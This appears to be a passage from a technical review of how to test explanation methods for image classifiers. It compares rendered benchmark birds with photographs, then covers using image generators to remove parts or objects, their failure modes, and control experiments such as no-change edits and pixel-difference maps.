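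Matching the scenes is important because average accuracy can be misleading. The network recognised the rendered bowl in 17.5% of images with a plain white background, compared with 84% of ImageNet's photographs of bowls. It recognised the baseball in 100% of the renders and 66% of the photographs. These figures compare one digital object with many real ones, so they don't isolate the effect of rendering. In the matched test, the bowl was among the more reliable objects.

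But the 85% only concerns whether the network was right. A network could classify a bird correctly in both a render and a photograph while relying on the beak in one and the tail in the other. Leclerc and colleagues also didn't remove parts or test explanation methods in the studio. Their closest experiment to part removal used renders of a coffee mug and changed only the liquid inside. The network's prediction stayed the same for all the liquids in only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee, and water or milk made other predictions, such as "bucket" or "pill bottle", more common. This shows that renders can reveal what a network trained on photographs relies on, but Leclerc and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with a real mug.

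Part removal could be tested on matched photographs and renders of a physical object with detachable parts. The FunnyBirds parts already exist as 3D models, so someone could print a few birds with detachable beaks, wings and tails and photograph them with and without each part. If ranking the parts by logit drop gave the same order in the photographs as in matching renders, this would be direct evidence that measured influence carries over to photographs.

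### Which questions each kind of image can settle

Rendered images are better for testing whether an explanation method can describe a known kind of behaviour. An experimenter can test whether the method ranks parts correctly, how it treats two parts that provide the same evidence, and whether its explanation changes appropriately with the target class. In FunnyBirds, the experimenter can check the answers against all 32 combinations of parts.

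Photographs are better for choosing a method and its settings for a classifier that people will use, and they are necessary for measuring how much less accurate a more explainable network is. For these purposes, a good result on FunnyBirds is at most a reason to include a method in the comparison. The difference for ViT-B/16 shows that even the choice of network can depend on the dataset.

Some benchmarks lie between the two. *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviews sixteen ways to build image tests with known or partly known answers. One approach arranges photographs of different classes in a mosaic and measures how much relevance an explanation assigns to the photographs of the class in question. This uses real images and doesn't require retraining, but it tests whether the explanation finds the right photograph,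 not the right part. Another approach adds an artificial cue, such as a watermark, that a classifier must use to be accurate.

Their review found no consensus on which evaluation techniques work best. Most of the sixteen proposals don't analyse the earlier ones, so it is difficult to tell whether a disagreement comes from the images, the networks or the scoring. The experiments on FunnyBirds and ImageNet also used older classifiers, from VGG16 to the vision transformer, so they can't show whether explanations of newer models that combine images and text behave the same way. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that simpler convolutional networks remain widely used because they are efficient and the newer models take a lot of computing power to run.

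Hesse and colleagues recommend evaluating new explanation methods with both FunnyBirds and tests on natural images, such as those in Quantus, a collection of evaluation measures. Good results on both are stronger evidence than good results on either alone. A method that does well only on FunnyBirds may depend on clean scenes or on the special training, while one that does well only on photographs may be good at finding the object but poor at ranking its parts.

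To find out why the results differ, researchers should change one thing at a time. They could start by running the 16-patch test on the rendered birds. If explanations of ViT-B/16 still score higher than those of ResNet-50, the reversal on ImageNet probably comes from the photographs or from how the networks learned to classify them. If the ViT-B/16 explanations score lower, the use of patches instead of parts is the more likely reason. The test would require fine-tuning the existing networks on birds with one blank patch, but no new images.

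Neither test can determine how much an ordinary photograph classifier relies on a real bird's beak, because FunnyBirds measures a classifier of invented birds and the ImageNet test measures patches that may contain only some of the beak. The experimenter has to remove the beak from the photograph itself to measure that.

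## Removing parts and objects from photographs with image generators

To measure how much a classifier relies on the beak in a photograph, an experimenter needs a second image that differs only in the beak. A photograph has no 3D description to render again, but an image generator can draw an approximation. The experimenter locates the beak, by marking its pixels or naming it in an instruction, and has the generator redraw the image without it. After checking that the beak is gone and that little else has changed, the experimenter runs the classifier on both images and calculates

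f(photograph) − f(edited photograph).

The drop in the classifier's score is calculated the same way as for rendered birds, but the image without the beak is less reliable. The original photograph doesn't show what was behind the beak, so the generator fills the space with what usually appears in such a place. Any other change it makes to the image also affects the drop.

### Filling a masked region

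In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) deleted regions of photographs and had a generative model fill them in, using the rest of the image as a guide. Ideally, the classifier's output without region r is an average over all plausible fillings:

p(c | x without r) = average of p(c | x with r refilled),

where p(c | …) is the probability of class c. To test the fillings, Chang and colleagues deleted random pixels from 1,000 photographs. Random deletion should leave the object recognisable, so a good filling should keep the probability of the correct class high. It stayed much higher with their two strongest generators than with the mean colour, a blur or random colours. They acknowledge that the method can't be better than the generator.

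A year later, in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) removed whole birds from 1,000 photographs. The classifier Inception-v3 identified 92.3% of the birds in the original photographs. It still identified 26.4% when the birds were blurred, 13.3% when they were replaced with grey, 8.9% when a generator filled the hole, and 4.4% when the hole was filled with noise. Noise gave the lowest figure but isn't necessarily the best method, because it can disrupt a classifier as well as remove evidence. Some of the 8.9% identified after the generator filled the hole may be correct guesses from the habitat.

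Filling works less well for parts, because a generator tends to replace a missing part with a similar one. *Visual Jenga* (2025) uses this tendency to measure how strongly the rest of a scene implies an object. It masks the object, has a generator fill the hole several times, and measures how much the results vary. If the generator keeps drawing the same kind of object, the rest of the scene implies that object. By this measure, the rest of a goldfinch strongly implies its beak, so a good generator would draw the beak again, and the logit would hardly fall even if the classifier relied on the beak. Averaging over plausible fillings keeps the correlations in the data, as the observational Shapley values do, so it doesn't measure what happens when the beak is absent.

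### Changing one attribute or removing one object

Newer generators accept instructions, so an experimenter can ask for a bird with a different breast pattern or a street without a car. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used one of these generators, Flux2, to make two sets of image pairs for *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the internal values of a larger network as a list of units, only a few of which are active for any image. It learns to reconstruct the original values from those few units. Researchers hope each unit will correspond to something recognisable, such as stripes. Klotz and colleagues trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 units on the outputs of two image networks, CLIP and DINOv2. In most of them, 32 units were active at a time.

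synCUB starts with bird photographs from CUB-200-2011, restricted to 33 species. Flux2 received a base photograph and a second photograph showing the desired attribute, such as a spotted breast. The instruction was to change only that attribute and keep the bird's identity, pose and background. synCOCO starts with COCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes with labelled objects from 80 categories. Flux2 removed every object of one category from each scene: the category with the fewest objects or, in a tie, the one with the largest object. synCOCO doesn't include added objects, because adding them could make a scene implausible, such as a dining room with a car in it.

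To check the edits, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 to recognise the attributes and objects in the original photographs. They flagged a pair for review if the model got the changed label wrong in either image, which happened for 54% of the synCUB pairs and 72% of the synCOCO pairs. Four of the researchers reviewed the flagged pairs.

| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Change | One bird attribute | One object category removed |
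| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |
| Who checked the kept pairs | People checked only the flagged ones | People checked all of them |

The classifier was a poor substitute for human review. On synCOCO, people rejected 903 of the 2,504 pairs that it had passed (36%), mostly because part of the object remained, and accepted 933 of the 1,488 flagged pairs they examined (63%). In a blind second review of synCUB, they rejected 20.7% of a sample of flagged pairs and 10.7% of a sample of unflagged ones, so roughly one in ten of the pairs that nobody checked is probably bad. The human standard seems to have varied too, since the original review removed only 130 flagged pairs, about 8% of them, compared with 20.7% of the sample in the second review.

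Klotz and colleagues then tested whether the autoencoders' units respond to the edits. For each attribute, they selected up to three units whose activity on real photographs best matched the human annotations. They chose the units one after another, so that each new unit covered images the earlier ones had missed. An attribute counts as detected if at least one of its units is active. The score for a set of edits is

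TAPAScore = (average change in detecting the added attribute) − (average change in detecting the removed one).

Suppose Flux2 changes the breast pattern from solid to spotted in 100 bird photographs. If the units for "spotted" switch on in 40 of the 100 before-and-after pairs and off in 5, the first average is (40 − 5)/100 = 0.35. If the units for "solid" switch on in 10 pairs and off in 30, the second average is (10 − 30)/100 = −0.20. The score is the first average minus the second, or 0.55. For synCOCO, the score uses only the second term.

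The TAPAScore was close to zero for an untrained autoencoder and for random activity, as it should be. Some existing measures barely distinguished these two from trained autoencoders, and one rated the untrained autoencoder higher. For one type of autoencoder trained on CLIP's outputs for birds, agreement with the annotations improved up to 2,048 units, while the TAPAScore, which measures the response to the edits, peaked early and then fell sharply. A unit can therefore be active on most photographs of spotted breasts without responding when spots appear. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate numbers of units, although with DINOv2 the decline was milder and one type of autoencoder improved with size.

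They also measured how often units switched on or off for attributes that the edit wasn't meant to change. This happened in 21% of cases on synCUB and 12% on synCOCO. They call this drift low and take it as evidence that the units are selective, but one in five seems high for a dataset meant to change one attribute at a time. The units may be unselective, or Flux2 may have changed other things in the image. The reviewers' categories suggest the second explanation, because they appear to have kept synCUB pairs with unintended changes as long as the requested change was there. An edit that asked for no change would help separate the two explanations.

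These experiments measure units in an autoencoder, not the logits of a classifier. The synCUB image pairs could also be used to measure a bird classifier, by running it on both images of a pair and subtracting the logits.

### Removing concepts from ImageNet photographs

Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) measured a classifier's output in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*. They mainly asked whether generated images can replace real ones in explanations based on concepts such as "striped" or "grass". Methods for producing such explanations average a network's internal values over example images of a concept and over other images. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that represents the concept. The explanation method Visual-TCAV then estimates how much the concept contributed to a class, for example stripes to "zebra".

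The experiment covered 41 concepts, each paired with an ImageNet class. For every concept, Astolfi and colleagues had 50 to 120 real images and generated 200 more with each of three generators (Flux 1.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-Image-1). They used four classifiers, from VGG-16 to the more recent ConvNeXt.

The generated images only partly matched the real ones. The cosine similarity between the real and generated directions averaged 0.54 to 0.59, where 1 means the same direction. Generated images of a concept also resembled one another more than real ones did, so they probably cover less of its natural variety. The importance scores differed by about 0.04 on average. That difference is small compared with the score of 0.193 for "honeycombed" in the class honeycomb, but five times the score of 0.008 for "grass" in the class golf ball, both computed with real images.

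Next, they took 50 photographs of each class and had GPT-Image-1 remove the concept, using the same instruction each time to remove it completely and keep the image as similar as possible. In one example, they removed the grass, the roundness or the plastic from a photograph of a golf ball. The concept's importance fell by 0.031 on average when they calculated it from real concept images, but only by 0.013 to 0.016 when they used generated ones.

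To check that the removal had worked, they compared the fall in importance, calculated from real concept images, with the fall in the class probability. The rank correlation across concepts and classifiers was 0.656. The class probability therefore tended to fall further for concepts whose importance fell further, as expected if the removal had worked.

Bad edits could produce the same correlation. Both quantities come from the same edited photographs and classifier, so an edit that damaged the whole image could lower both. Some removals also change the correct label. A beer glass without glass or a stone wall without stone may no longer belong to its class, in which case the classifier should assign that class a lower probability. Wang and Lu avoid this problem when training their correction module by using only pairs in which the removal doesn't change the correct label.

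Other concepts in the list, such as tattoos on zebras or asparagus on stone walls, were probably absent from most of the photographs, so any drop for these pairs would mainly come from redrawing the image. Reporting these pairs separately would have provided a useful control. Astolfi and colleagues report no human review of the edits, and the correlation of 0.656 is not a substitute for one.

### How an edit can go wrong

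**Traces of the part remain.** The editor may remove most of a beak but leave its tip or its shadow. The classifier still receives some of the evidence, so the drop in its score usually understates how much it relies on the part. Incomplete removal was the main reason for rejecting synCOCO pairs. *PROVE* (2026), a benchmark for object removal, has a GPT model rate each result from 1 to 5 for removal, naturalness and physical detail. The naturalness and detail ratings can't exceed the removal rating, so a realistic image that still contains the object gets a low score.

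**Other regions change.** An editor that redraws the whole photograph may also alter the bird's eye or smooth its feathers. The drop then reflects all of these changes and can be too large or too small. The extra changes are easy to miss by eye when the new feathers look as natural as the old ones, but comparing the two images pixel by pixel reveals them.

**The generator may replace a part instead of removing it.** A shorter beak or a beak-like tuft of feathers may appear where the beak was, in which case the experimenter has measured the effect of a swap. *PROVE* uses its GPT model to check for unwanted additions, including a "ghost figure" and a "floating object". Agarwal and Nguyen found a similar problem when they kept the bird and had the generator fill in the background, which then contained feathers and beaks.

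Generators' tendency to produce familiar images also affects attempts to change an attribute. While working on *SUB*, a benchmark of birds with one substituted attribute, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) asked a generator for a blue jay with a yellow crown and got an ordinary blue jay. To fix this, they generated two images from the same random noise, one of a blue jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. At each step, they averaged the generator's predictions for the two images wherever these were similar. They gradually reduced this averaging so that the images could diverge, and discarded the second image at the end.

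Even then, they had to select images strictly. They generated 500 images for each combination of species and attribute, used a visual question-answering model to check for the attribute, and kept the 50 images with the highest confidence scores. Of 1,485 combinations, 831 passed this stage and 768 remained after people reviewed samples, leaving 38,400 images. People identified the new attribute correctly 94.0% of the time.

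Even a perfect edit that removes a goldfinch's beak produces a bird that is out-of-distribution for a classifier trained on ordinary photographs. *SUB* tests how several concept bottleneck models respond to unfamiliar birds with one attribute changed. One model identified the relevant attributes correctly 95.9% of the time on real photographs, but on the *SUB* images it detected the new attribute only 40.8% of the time and still reported the old one 48.4% of the time. The best model detected 45.7% of the new attributes. Bader and colleagues conclude that such models infer attributes from the species instead of finding them in the image, much as Ngo and colleagues found with rendered birds.

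*SUB* can't be used to measure a drop in the logit, because its generator draws each bird from scratch and there is no original photograph to compare it with. But it suggests a problem with editing photographs. If the goldfinch logit stays high without the beak, the classifier may have enough other evidence, or it may be responding to the new image in a way from which we can learn little about how it classifies ordinary birds. The other logits may help distinguish these cases. A rise in the logits for other finches would make sense, but a rise in the logit for jigsaw puzzles would suggest that the image has confused the classifier.

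If experimenters added edited photographs to the training images, as Hesse and colleagues did with incomplete rendered birds, the classifier would learn to associate the generator's characteristic textures with any species that had more edited photographs than the others. The experimenters would also be measuring a retrained classifier instead of the original.

### Controls for edited photographs

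The simplest control is to send the photograph through the same generator with an instruction to change nothing. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies this test to Qwen3.5-9B, a model that answers questions about images. On 500 photographs, redrawing without edits changed the model's answer in 3.6% of cases, or 8.0% when the model reasoned step by step. Removing an object had a much larger effect, so redrawing alone can't explain the results. The effect of redrawing might be larger or smaller for a classifier or with a different generator, so each combination needs its own test.

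A second control is to remove something irrelevant, such as a twig about the size of the beak. Unlike the no-change edit, this requires the generator to produce new content. The table shows made-up results for a photograph of a goldfinch.

| Image | Goldfinch logit | Drop from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 11.0 | |
| Redrawn with no change requested | 9.9 | 1.1 |
| Redrawn without a twig | 9.6 | 1.4 |
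| Redrawn without the beak | 8.0 | 3.0 |

The beak edit lowers the logit by 3.0, but 1.1 of this also appears when nobody asks for a change. Subtracting gives

3.0 − 1.1 = 1.9.

The original photograph cancels out of this calculation, because

(11.0 − 8.0) − (11.0 − 9.9) = 9.9 − 8.0.

The corrected figure therefore compares two redrawn images, and it isolates the effect of the beak only if the beak is the only difference between them. This is unlikely, because the generator may almost copy the photograph when it has nothing to change but redraw the whole head when it removes the beak. With the twig as the control, the estimate would be 3.0 − 1.4 = 1.6.

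The effects of redrawing the image and removing the beak may not be additive either. Smoother feathers might lower the classifier's score by 1.1 points for a complete goldfinch but by more for a beakless one, because the classifier then has to rely on the feathers. Subtracting the effect measured with the no-change image also doesn't remove the effect of showing the classifier an animal it has never seen, because the no-change image still shows a complete bird.

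Generators also give different results each time. Suppose the removal edit lowers the logit by 3.0, and five no-change edits lower it by 0.3, 0.7, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.0. The no-change edits average 1.1, but correcting with a single one gives an influence between 1.0 and 2.7. Experimenters therefore need to run both edits several times and report the spread with the average.

Subtracting the no-change drop can't correct a ranking of parts, because it reduces the drops for this goldfinch's beak, wings and tail by the same 1.1. Their order stays the same, and so does an explanation's rank correlation with them. If removing a wing damages the image more than removing a beak, each part needs its own control of a similar size.

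*What Generation Knows* (2026) describes a way to make such a control. It first calculates how much each pixel p changed between the original image I and the edited image I′:

e(p) = ⅓ · Σ (I′(p) − I(p))², summed over red, green and blue.

The control finds the quarter of the changed pixels with the largest differences and slightly widens the area they cover. It then alters the original image inside this area by the same overall amount as the removal did, without moving or redrawing the subject, and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. In the goldfinch example, the bird would keep its beak, but the pixels around the beak would change as much as in the removal. This controls for the size and location of the change, but not for the textures the generator introduces.

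The same pixel differences show whether an edit changed only the intended area. If e(p) is high on the wing after an instruction to remove the beak, the experimenter can reject the image or paste the original pixels back outside the beak's surroundings. Pasting removes unwanted changes, but it can leave a visible seam and would restore the beak's shadow on a branch. A map of the differences is more useful than an overall similarity score. For one video removal method, *PROVE* found that two common similarity scores improved when the generator ran for fewer steps, although the results looked clearly worse.

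People still have to look at the images, given the 36% rejection rate on synCOCO. Reviewers should see unflagged pairs as well as flagged ones, without knowing how the classifier responded, and at least two people should judge some of the same pairs. They should record separately whether the part is gone, whether something has replaced it, and whether anything else has changed. The results should include the number of rejected edits because rejection changes which photographs remain. Klotz and colleagues lost every pair in which Flux2 tried to remove a computer mouse, so their dataset cannot be used to study that category. If the editor usually fails on small or partly hidden beaks, the average influence will mostly reflect birds whose beaks are large and easy to see.
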